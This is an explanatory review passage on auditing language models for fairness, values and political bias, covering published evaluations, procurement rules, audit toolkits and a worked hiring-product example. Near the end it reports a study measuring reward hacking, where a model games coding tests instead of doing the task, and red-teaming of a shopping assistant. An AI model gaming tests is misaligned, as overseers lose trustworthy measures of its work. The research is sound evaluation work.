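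Part of the drop from 0.73 probably comes from the scoring. Ratings and choices concern the same written responses, so the same value labels apply to both. Free answers are new text that needs its own labels, and these depend heavily on who or what assigns them. One scoring model found no values in 47% of the free answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. Each agreed with a third scorer on the most prominent value in only about one in three answers. Human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.42.

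Chetvergov and colleagues therefore allow only narrow conclusions. A rating shows what a model endorses in isolation, and a choice shows what it picks in that conflict, provided the result holds when the order changes. A label on a free answer shows what a named scorer found in the text. No configuration had enough scorable answers to support the claim that ratings and free answers share one profile, so the researchers treat it as unproven, not false.

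When the researchers set a model's earlier free answer against the prewritten responses, all 17 configurations that met the criteria favoured their own answer. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the prewritten response) to +1 (always its own). This was the most consistent result, but it may have little to do with values, because a model might favour its own style of writing. The order of the options also affected choices in all 18 configurations where the researchers could test this properly.

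A smaller experiment compared stated values with advice more directly. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of Schwartz's values they would encourage in someone seeking advice, then had them give the advice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Three of the four scored lower when they reasoned step by step first. The scoring is strict, because it counts a mismatch whenever a model names a value such as security and then gives advice that doesn't touch on it, although good advice rarely covers every value the adviser holds.

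For the recruiters' assistant, the free-form answers matter most because they are what recruiters will read. An auditor with a limited budget should spend it on collecting realistic questions and having people check the scorer's labels, rather than on a questionnaire.

### When "should" becomes "should not"

Even a simple question about one action can give an unstable result. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob. Some prompts proposed that he should rob the shop, and others that he should not. A third, more complicated version proposed that he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the shop.

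The researchers counted agreement with "should" as endorsing the action, and did the same for disagreement with "should not". With 30 repetitions of each prompt, the rates of endorsement were:

| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it requires the action | 100% | 57% | 44% |

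The small models, which had between one and four billion parameters, agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. They mostly disagreed with whatever they read, so these results do not show that they came to favour robbery and similar acts. Elkins and Chun point out that the third version also changes more than the negation. A model that disagrees with it may be reacting to the idea of not saving the daughter.

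Agree-or-disagree scoring adds its own error. Two trained annotators read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations. Of the 102 responses that the scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not, and in 25 of those the explanation opposed the action. The annotators' labels imply that actual support, across all the models, was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The automatic scoring showed the opposite pattern, with about 28% for "should" and just over 40% for "should not". The sample is small, but an auditor who relied on the automatic scores could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

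Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge did not solve this problem. It matched the human labels 81% of the time, but it never recorded that a model had abstained. Instead, it forced hedged answers into "supports" or "opposes", as the original question had.

The commercial models were steadier on average, but in the robbery dilemma the US models' rate rose from 40% to 98% when the proposal became "should not". Across all the dilemmas, agreement between pairs of models fell from 73% to 59%. Rewording also changed answers in Gan and colleagues' stereotype tests, but here the auditor knows in advance which answers are consistent. To be consistent, a model that agrees that the man should rob the shop must disagree that he should not. An auditor can therefore ask both versions, let the model answer "it depends", and report a value only if it appears in both.

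### Job titles with no neutral option

Sometimes a model has to express a value because every available word carries one. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, studied 50 sets of job titles and similar nouns, such as "firefighter", "firewoman" and "fireman". In 14,229 prompts, they asked four models to improve sentences from personal web pages, varying the noun and what the prompt revealed about the writer's gender.

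The models usually replaced gendered words with neutral ones, especially for nonbinary people. They did so more often when the prompt stated the person's gender or pronouns than when it only used a pronoun. In one example, a model kept "fireman" when the prompt used the person's pronoun but changed it to "firefighter" when the prompt stated the same pronoun.

Even people who want more inclusive language disagree about when to use neutral job titles such as "firefighter". Feminist reformers recommended neutral titles for everyone, to weaken the link between jobs and gender. Later trans-inclusive reformers also favour neutral titles when someone's gender is unknown, but they want writers to use a gendered title if the person has chosen it. A trans woman who calls herself a "firewoman" may feel that "firefighter" erases her gender.

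This choice arises whenever the hiring product summarises an application. The summary can repeat the applicant's own title or replace it with a neutral one. An auditor must decide which policy the summaries should follow before marking either as an error.

### A shared list of values, taken from law

One response to this disagreement is to agree on a list of values first. Wang and Singh (2024), in *It Is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework*, propose that computer and data scientists build a shared collection of rules for testing chatbots. Each rule would contain a question, the value it checks, the expected answer and a source for that answer. Anyone could run the rules on a new model and publish the results in the same format. Wang and Singh drew on American anti-discrimination laws, including the Civil Rights Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, to show that the values are not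 just their own.

They tried the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four kinds of task:

- **Facts about jobs.** Both models described salaries, duties and entry requirements without gender bias, and passed.
- **Interview questions.** GPT-3.5 refused to write questions "based on race and gender" but wrote them for "a black female programmer". For a disabled programmer, it suggested asking about medical appointments, which Wang and Singh say is illegal in the United States. GPT-4 passed.
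- **Code.** When they asked for a program to identify good programmers by age, GPT-3.5 wrote one that selected people between 25 and 40. GPT-4 warned that this was unethical.
- **Stories and poems.** Both models wrote about workers in many occupations, and the share of female characters closely followed the share of women in each job. Wang and Singh gave them a fail.

The law gives good support for the rule about interview questions, because it restricts what an employer may ask, but no anti-discrimination law sets a rule for the pronouns in stories or poems. Wang and Singh ask whether the right share of female pronouns would be half, the share of women in the population, or the share of women in the occupation, and then test against half. About 88% of American nurses are women, and nine of GPT-3.5's ten short stories about nurses used female pronouns. This result fails a 50/50 rule but passes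 a rule that stories should reflect the workforce.

The proposal's claim to rest on shared values is therefore only partly sound. In the proposal, "our community" means computing researchers, and two of them wrote all the rules in the trial. They expect a full version to need hearings, debates and votes, and they accept that governments may set different standards. Their format is still useful because it lets people see and challenge each expected answer. But a value written into law has the support of one country's legislature at one time, which doesn't amount to general agreement.

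### What the US government requires

American policy soon showed how quickly official values can change. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explained to agencies how to apply them. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

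The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of a dogma. Harper (2026) quotes this wording in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, but Vought leaves it out. A developer who adjusted a model so that half the nurses in its stories were men, for the sake of gender equity, would satisfy Wang and Singh's rule but might violate the order.

Under Vought's memo, agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. They may also ask how the vendor tested for bias, for instance with pairs of political prompts. But Vought names no metric or maximum acceptable score, so an auditor can use the memo to check whether a vendor supplied the documents, but not whether a model is neutral enough.

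Agencies now also use different wording. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, changed its contract clause several times in 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the March draft called for "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and the June draft removed that qualification. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the final version took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops most of the language about ideology. The clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective.

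However, the clause also lets the government run its own tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. By contrast, in its guidance of 20 October, the Pentagon keeps both principles and calls compliance mandatory, but lets its offices adapt the contract language to each purchase.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

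Vendors have to find their own ways to show that a model is neutral, and two of the largest have published their methods. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 American political and cultural topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A neutral question about the border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

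A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The standard comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than older ones, meaning their answers were less biased. Strongly liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero.

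Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as essays defending Democratic and Republican health policies. Its main measure is even-handedness, meaning whether the model gives both sides equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The evaluation separately records how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

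| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bias means | Any of five faults in an answer | Unequal help for opposing sides |
| Each answer is compared with | A written standard | The answer to the opposite request |
| Main judge model | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | OpenAI's own | Six models from five companies |

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might write a detailed, angry essay for whichever side the user supports. Essays for opposing sides would be equally helpful, so the model could score highly for even-handedness, but OpenAI's judge would penalise both for inflaming the user's views.

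In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual background instructions, which told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect their absence.

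Both companies tested their own models against their own definitions and used their own models as the main judges. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing its prompts and grading instructions and by repeating part of the scoring with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of individual pairs. Human raters agreed on only 85%, though judge models can share errors. The two judges differed most over Llama 4, and their disagreement was about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

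Users' opinions could provide a standard from outside the companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. Users' opinions measure whether people trust an answer, which matters to anyone offering a chatbot to the public. But an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who has the facts wrong, so a model tuned to seem neutral could become less truthful.

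### Whether a definition of neutrality can be neutral

Each of these definitions depends on a judgement that people on different sides would make differently. OpenAI expects balance where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, so someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Anthropic wants its models to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which requires a decision about where consensus exists. The executive order gives one political programme as its example of dogma, and supporters of that programme are unlikely to consider the order neutral.

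Balance can also conflict with accuracy. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one side, a model that reports it faithfully will present a weaker case for the other side, and will score lower on a test that rewards equally strong evidence for both. The federal principles require both truth and neutrality, but include no guidance on what a model should do when half the country rejects a well-supported finding.

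These problems support Poibeau's argument that no neutral norm exists, but the measurements still have value. Whether a model helps Democrats and Republicans equally on a published list of topics is a factual question, even if the choice of parties and topics was not neutral. Llama 4's 66% is far enough below the other scores to suggest a real difference in how it treated the two sides. Anyone who objects to the topics can rerun Anthropic's test with different ones.

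An auditor can also leave some of the judgement to the people whose views are being described. Anthropic says that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. An auditor could test this by asking committed supporters of each position whether they accept the model's account of it. The result would then depend less on the company's idea of fairness, although the auditor would still have to choose which positions to include.

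## Frameworks that separate audit tools so that they can be combined

To audit the recruiters' assistant, someone has to send it thousands of questions, label the answers, and ask people whether it describes their views fairly. These tasks require different tools and often different people, so several research groups have proposed ways to divide an audit into parts and then combine them.

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) make the most direct argument for combining audit tools. They write that "no single method can cover all generative AI-related risks in all contexts". Besides the conflict between definitions of fairness, they point to legitimate disagreement about what counts as harm and to competing values. For example, a company might make facial recognition less racially biased by collecting more data about individuals, but those people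 would lose some privacy.

This claim is weaker than saying that no method can be objective, because a formula could leave the auditor nothing to decide in one setting and still be useless in another. But Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar also accept that no audit can guarantee that a system is ethical in a universal sense. They suggest that the most important benefit of an audit may be to make implicit choices visible, and propose combining several kinds of audit.

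*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also works without an agreed right answer, by comparing models with one another. The first of its two tools converts answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It takes little computation to find differing answers this way. A judge model then labels the answers according to a written rubric, which gives a reason that people can read.

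The auditor still has to write the rubric and choose which models to compare. The comparison can show that two models differ, but not which is fairer. Any difference that the embeddings miss never reaches the judge. An auditor could guard against this by also sending the judge a random sample of the answers that the embeddings rated as similar.

### Three levels of audit

The *Blueprint* extends an approach that Mökander and colleagues developed for language models in 2023. It separates audits by what they examine:

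- **Governance audits** examine the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews its procedures, establishes who is responsible for what, and assembles a record of how the company built the model. This requires access to staff, documents and training data.
- **Model audits** test the model after its initial training and before its release. The auditor needs the same access to the model as its developer has.
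- **Application audits** test a product that uses the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and suits the model, then studies how the outputs affect different groups. The ability to submit inputs and see outputs is often enough.

Each audit produces information that the others can use. For the hiring product, the governance audit would determine whether the developer allows customers to use its model to screen job applicants. The model audit would list known weaknesses, such as poor performance on text by people writing in a second language, and the application auditor would check whether the vendor had allowed for them. The application audit would produce logs of how the product scored real applicants, which the developer could use to revise the model. The governance auditor would then check that the developer has some way of acting on those logs.

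Fairness has to be assessed mainly in the application audit. A model audit can trace a bias to the training data, but Mökander and colleagues point out that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and jurisdiction, so it is hard to assess meaningfully from the model alone. Yet they want governance and model audits to be obligatory for every developer and application audits to be selective. For fairness, this seems backwards. Regulators could still select hiring products for auditing, but any product they left out would not undergo the only audit that compares how it treats different groups.

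Passing findings from one audit to the next is also less reliable than it looks. Different organisations may carry out the three audits, since a specialist in corporate governance may know little about testing models. Governance reports usually stay private, so the hiring product's auditor would depend on extracts that the governance auditor can prepare for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

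Auditors also have to choose which characteristics of the model to test. Mökander and colleagues recommend characteristics that relate to a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to products, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Such lists are judgements and can differ. The *Blueprint* keeps the first three characteristics but drops truthfulness.

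The *Blueprint* also distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which are open-ended inquiries into what could go wrong. It assigns compliance audits to the application level, because nobody can write a standard that covers everything a general-purpose model might do. It adds that any fixed procedure may become obsolete as systems grow more autonomous and adaptable, a limitation the 2023 paper did not list.

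### Tools for each stage of an audit

The three levels specify what an auditor should examine but not which tools to use. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 audit tools, counting documents and services as well as software, and sorted them by the stage of an audit at which people use them. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations.

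| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm |
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Getting access through the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Analysing performance | 116 | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets |
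| Campaigning for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. Of the many tools in the standards row, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% include any code or data. Only six tools help affected people take part in setting a standard. Among the tools for analysing performance, 27 measure fairness and two support qualitative analysis, such as close reading of interviews.

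Practitioners also described work for which the researchers found no tools. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the job was working out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and how to combine them. The researchers also found no registry where auditors could publish their reports.

How an auditor gets data affects who controls the audit. For-profit companies built 75% of the tools that give access through the audited company, but only 19% of the tools for collecting data independently. Collecting data independently also carries risks. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

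The taxonomy puts the stages in order, but it doesn't make one tool's output usable as input for the next. One practitioner described having to find open-source tools and "put them together ourselves", which takes expertise. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners that suggests this is normal. In that survey, 62% used existing tools, but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit.

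Ojewale and colleagues stopped adding tools in September 2023 and found mostly English-language ones from Western organisations, so the counts are out of date and incomplete. Their list of stages is still useful for checking an audit plan. If the auditor of the hiring product has three metrics but no way to hear from rejected applicants, the plan has a gap at the first stage.

### From a use to its metrics

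*An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Bouchard, 2024) offers a way to choose among metrics. Each audit covers a "use case", defined as a model and the population of prompts it would receive in that use. The auditor tests the model on a sample of these prompts instead of a public benchmark. The choice of prompts can greatly affect the results. Bouchard cites research in which models were 26 to 101 times more likely to produce toxic text if the prompt was toxic.

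The auditor first identifies the model's task, then checks a few facts about the prompts and the decision:

| Task | Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | Any prompts | Toxic language |
| Writing text | Prompts mention a protected group | Stereotypes, and differences between answers to paired prompts |
| Classifying people | Groups should be selected at equal rates | Gap in selection rates |
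| Classifying people | A favourable decision helps the person | Gap in false negatives |
| Classifying people | A positive result leads to a penalty | Gap in false positives |
| Recommending items | Prompts mention a protected group | Differences between the lists for paired prompts |

The hiring product performs two of these tasks, writing summaries and classifying applicants. Under Bouchard's framework, the auditor would focus on false negatives, meaning qualified people whom the product screens out, because an interview helps an applicant. Bouchard leaves choices such as whether to also require equal selection rates to "stakeholder values". The framework thus rules out unsuitable metrics, but people still have to settle the main dispute about fairness in hiring.

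Even metrics for the same risk can give very different impressions. Suppose an auditor generates 25 summaries for each of 100 applications, and a scoring model finds one toxic summary for each of 20 applications and none for the rest. Two of Bouchard's metrics would give:

> Toxicity probability: 20 applications with at least one toxic summary ÷ 100 applications = 20%
>
> Toxic fraction: 20 toxic summaries ÷ 2,500 summaries = 0.8%

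The first figure is the chance that an application produces at least one toxic summary in 25 attempts, and the second, 0.8%, is the chance that any one summary is toxic. The product writes only one summary per applicant, so the second figure is closer to what applicants would experience. The first is more useful for finding applications that sometimes lead to toxic summaries.

Small technical choices also affect an audit's results. One metric compares the answers to paired prompts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. "Then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" have seven words each and share five, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. The sentences differ only in their pronouns, as one would expect from a fair model, so Bouchard advises masking such words before comparing, which raises the score to 1.

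**LangFair.** Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, turned the framework into a free software package. All five work on it at CVS Health, an American health-care company. The user supplies the prompts and the model. For tasks that involve writing text, the package can then do the rest:

1. It searches the prompts for words that refer to protected groups.
2. It collects the model's answers. If it has found such words, it also creates paired prompts by swapping them, and collects those answers too.
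3. It calculates the metrics that apply.

If the first step finds nothing, the package skips the paired comparison. This saves work, but the search can miss a great deal. Bouchard's example word list for men contains words such as "he", "son" and "uncle", but an application can reveal the applicant's gender without such words, for example by mentioning a women's college. Anthis and colleagues identified this weakness in fairness through unawareness. Bouchard concedes that a low risk of stereotyping remains even when no such words appear. Users can supply their own word lists, and the hiring product's auditor should add names, colleges and clubs.

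The package lets users replace some parts, such as the model that scores toxicity. Users can also choose whether to compare groups by difference or by ratio. In IBM's toolkit, the same pair of rates passed under one of these measures and failed under the other. An outside auditor can calculate all the package's metrics because they require only the language model's outputs.

Bouchard tested the framework on six use cases, each pairing one of three sets of prompts with one of two models, and found that bias varied substantially across the use cases. This supports testing each use separately.

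Unlike LangFair, which is for auditors who already have prompts, **SAGED** (Guan et al., 2024) also covers making them. It is named after its five stages: scraping text about the chosen groups, assembling it into test prompts, generating the model's responses, extracting features such as sentiment, and diagnosing disparities between groups. Each stage's output is the next stage's input, so an auditor can replace one stage and keep the others.

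SAGED also includes two corrections for bias that does not come from the model. It can put different groups into otherwise identical prompts and compare the results with a baseline, so that negative source text or a skewed scorer does not count against the model. The auditor still has to decide which groups to compare, where to scrape the text and which feature to extract. A pipeline that extracts only sentiment will not detect a summary that is positive in tone but leaves out an applicant's main qualification.

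### Components that declare what they need

Combining tools from several packages often fails for mundane reasons. For instance, some metrics need the probability that a model gives to a whole word, but many models split words into pieces. FairPy, an earlier toolkit, reported that some of its metrics failed for this reason.

Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026), in *FairLMs*, try to prevent such problems with a library in which every component declares what it requires. The library, which they released in September, contains 33 metrics, 14 mitigation components (methods for reducing bias) and 14 diagnostics. A declaration lists the types of model that the component works with, what it must be able to obtain from the model, and what evidence the user has to supply. Requirements vary widely:

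| Component | Type | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word association test | Metric | The model's embeddings of words |
| CrowS-Pairs score | Metric | The probabilities that the model gives to hidden words |
| Equal-opportunity gap | Metric | Decisions, correct answers and each person's group |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Mitigation | The training text and a list of sensitive terms |
| Adversarial debiasing | Mitigation | Control over the model's training |
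| Group-aware thresholding | Mitigation | Scores, correct answers and each person's group |

Before running anything, the library compares the declarations with the model and data the user has chosen. If the auditor of the hiring product could only submit applications and read the results, the check would rule out the CrowS-Pairs score, because the product does not reveal word probabilities. It would also rule out the equal-opportunity gap unless the auditor could specify which applicants were qualified. The auditor would learn this before paying for thousands of queries.

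The parts share formats, so once a user has adapted a model to the library, every compatible metric can use it, and several metrics can use the same set of words. Each result comes with the settings that produced it, the library version, and a code that identifies the exact data.

**Diagnostics.** FairLMs has separate diagnostics for the test data and the scorer, and they run without the audited model. The data diagnostics check whether a dataset represents the relevant groups, whether stereotypes have leaked into it, or whether the way it was built introduced a bias. Before sending anything to the hiring product, an auditor could check whether the invented applications include enough older people, and whether the scorer rates a harmless summary as more toxic because it mentions a religion.

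To test whether a dataset is representative, the auditor has to choose a reference distribution, such as the nursing workforce or the people who apply to this employer. The library cannot choose one for the auditor, but it records the choice so that others can see it.

**Mitigation.** Reducing bias is normally the auditee's job. An auditor who designed the fix and then tested it would be reviewing their own work. An independent auditor could still use the function that runs the same metrics on the original and modified systems. Zhang and colleagues leave it to the user to make sure both runs use the same test cases.

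The library's checks cover only declared requirements. The equal-opportunity gap would accept prejudiced managers' ratings as correct answers and run without an error.

Other researchers offer single components instead of a whole library. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents BAFA, a method that estimates a gap between groups with fewer queries and puts bounds on the estimate. It uses a surrogate, a small model that the auditor runs alongside the audited one. An auditor who knows more about the audited system can swap in a better-matched surrogate. The paper describes the method as a building block, not a finished tool, and warns that a model can have tight bounds on the chosen metric and still cause substantial harm that the metric does not capture.

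### Dividing the work between auditors

One auditor may not have enough queries to cover every kind of job. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes AUDITOPUS, a method for several auditors to share the work. Each auditor sends its own queries to the model and passes only summary statistics to a few of the others, so the queries, which may be sensitive, stay private. Every auditor then estimates the model's fairness from all the statistics it has received.

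Auditors need to share statistics because they can't simply average their separate results. Suppose one auditor tests warehouse jobs and another tests office jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |
| Office jobs | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 84 of 120 (70%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 40 points |

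Each of the two auditors finds perfect demographic parity, but the combined figures show a gap of 40 points. Averaging their two results would give a gap of zero.

However, the combined figure is not necessarily the right one. The whole gap here arises because most people in group B applied for the job with the lower selection rate. If they chose that job freely, the product may have done nothing wrong, but if the product steered them towards it, the 40-point gap would be the important result. The auditors have to agree on which population they are auditing before they pool anything.

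### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI systems can also take over parts of an audit. An early example is AdaTest++, which Rastogi and colleagues presented in 2023. A language model suggests further tests to find failures, and a person organises the results and decides what to pursue.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) argue that tools of this kind add AI at one point and leave the rest of the division of labour unstated. Their workflow, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, assigns every activity in advance. They based it on earlier research and 15 consultations with practitioners in online retail.

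| Phase | Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Explore what to ask the system | An agent suggests, the auditor chooses |
| Investigate | Inspect the answers and decide how to continue | The auditor |
| Deliberate | Reflect on which answers are failures | An agent flags, the auditor confirms or dismisses |
| Deliberate | Report the findings | An agent drafts, the auditor edits and submits |
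| Interpret | Synthesise findings from many audits | An agent |
| Interpret | Review which findings matter | The organisation's specialists |

A shared record connects the activities. Each audit produces a transcript, the agents' assessments and the auditor's report. The last agent sorts these records by type of failure, method of attack and product. If an auditor and an agent disagree, the specialists see both opinions.

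Park and colleagues tested the workflow by having 71 students look for any kind of failure, including bias, in a shopping assistant. Most of the students had no experience of this work. One suggested method was to send requests that differed only in a characteristic of the user. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them.

The agents seemed to help. The share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% for the average student, and the average number of attack methods each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. As a group, though, the students had already covered every method and type of failure without the agents, so the agents mainly widened what each student tried.

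The rise in the success rate is hard to interpret because the students saw the agent's opinion before deciding for themselves which attempts had succeeded. They rated 43% of cases as high or critical in severity when they had help and 14% when they worked alone. The agents may have found worse failures or made ordinary ones look worse. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents.

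The students often accepted what the agents gave them, although the workflow was supposed to leave judgement to the human. One agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 cases, and the students entered the same type of failure in 96% of those. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student, comparing the reports written with and without AI, said that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

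The students did not always accept the agent's verdict, however. Only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful in the end, so the students finally judged that at least 224 of the flagged attacks had failed. They seem to have copied the agent's label more readily than its verdict. A mistaken label would still distort the summary the specialists see, because the last agent sorts the records by type of failure.

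Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people something to think about from help that does the thinking for them. An auditor who is given a suggested question still has to read the answer, but one who is given a finished assessment has little to do except agree. Suggestions can also influence people, and six students said that the agent's ideas had narrowed their own.

For the hiring product, reviewers could, as a simple precaution, decide whether a summary is dismissive before they see the judge model's label. Park and colleagues did not test this order, but it would at least provide an independent opinion to compare with the label. An auditor should also avoid using closely related models on both sides of an audit. In this study, the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots.

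The four specialists Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to check the agents as well as the shopping assistant. They asked how recent the suggested attacks were and whether they could replay a successful one after a fix. If the agents had changed in the meantime, a lower failure rate might not mean that the assistant had improved.

### When compatible tools measure different things

Software can combine audit tools even when their results should not be combined. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an auditing framework for people who don't write code, offers a check of "process fairness" that relies on agreement among several judge models. The equal-opportunity gap in FairLMs compares how often qualified people in different groups are selected. A dashboard could show both under the heading "fairness", even though the judge models might agree perfectly about a product that treats the groups very differently.

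Tools said to measure the same thing can also give conflicting results. FairLMs loads 16 benchmarks into shared formats, which saves a lot of work but does not improve the benchmarks' construct validity. The shared formats also make it easier to average scores, although Desai and colleagues found that rankings on different bias benchmarks often had little or no relationship.

The parts of an audit can also affect one another. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model probes another and a judge model scores the results. They gave the probing model extra material, such as transcripts of the audited model's performance on related benchmarks, and looked for three kinds of bad behaviour in coding tasks. The measured rate of reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) rose when the probing model had the transcripts.

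The rate also rose when the probing model received only the abstract of the related benchmark, and there was no effect when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently. The increase may therefore not mean that the transcripts helped the model find real weaknesses. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours. They conclude that measured rates depend heavily on how the user configures the tool, and recommend careful pilot tests. They did not study fairness, but an auditor who replaced one part of a fairness audit could run into the same problem.

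An auditor can also use pilot tests to check whether two tools agree, by running both on the same cases, including some with the kind of planted gap that Vohra and Ravikiran used. For value profiles, Rakshit and colleagues advise using alternative lists of values, human evaluation and specialists in the relevant field.

The tools can disagree even when both are working properly. Suppose LangFair's sentiment metric finds no difference between the summaries for groups A and B, but human readers find the summaries for group B more dismissive. A summary that describes "a cheerful candidate who would do well with close supervision" is positive in sentiment, but it could easily keep the candidate from getting an interview. The auditor should report the two results separately, because averaging them would hide the problem the readers found.

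## Combining tools for one scenario, with numbers

The auditor should decide whether the sentiment metric or the human readers determine the verdict based on which harm the audit set out to test. A full audit of the hiring product shows how to combine such choices. The product's results below are invented for illustration, but the formulas are standard and published studies support the main assumptions. In this version, the product shortlists about half of all applicants, and the fairness standard allows groups to differ by up to two percentage points on each measure.

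### Assigning a tool to each harm

The product scores applicants, summarises their applications and answers recruiters' questions. Each kind of output can cause different harms, so the auditor lists the harms first and then finds a tool for each.

| Harm | Tool | What the tool misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal scores | Matched pairs of applications that differ only in the name | Penalties for things that vary between groups, such as career breaks |
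| Demeaning summaries | A sentiment metric on every summary | Dismissive wording that sounds positive |
| Demeaning summaries | People who read a sample without knowing the applicants' groups | Rare cases outside the sample |
| Poorer service for some dialects | The same request to the recruiters' assistant in two dialects | Harm to applicants, who never use the assistant |

Employers' records can fill the gap in the first row, because the selection rates of real applicants reflect everything that differs between the groups. LangFair could run the sentiment comparison. The auditor could use the requirements declared in FairLMs to help rule out metrics that the product's outputs cannot support.

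The auditor uses two tools on summaries because sentiment alone is a weak test. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries from sets of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Average sentiment differed by less than 0.01 between any two groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the sentence in which the model judged the applicant's fit for the job sometimes changed a great deal. For one applicant for a chief executive job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that scores agency, or how far a sentence presents the person as taking charge, gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. Many readers would see a smaller difference, so the auditor should not rely on such a classifier without human checks.

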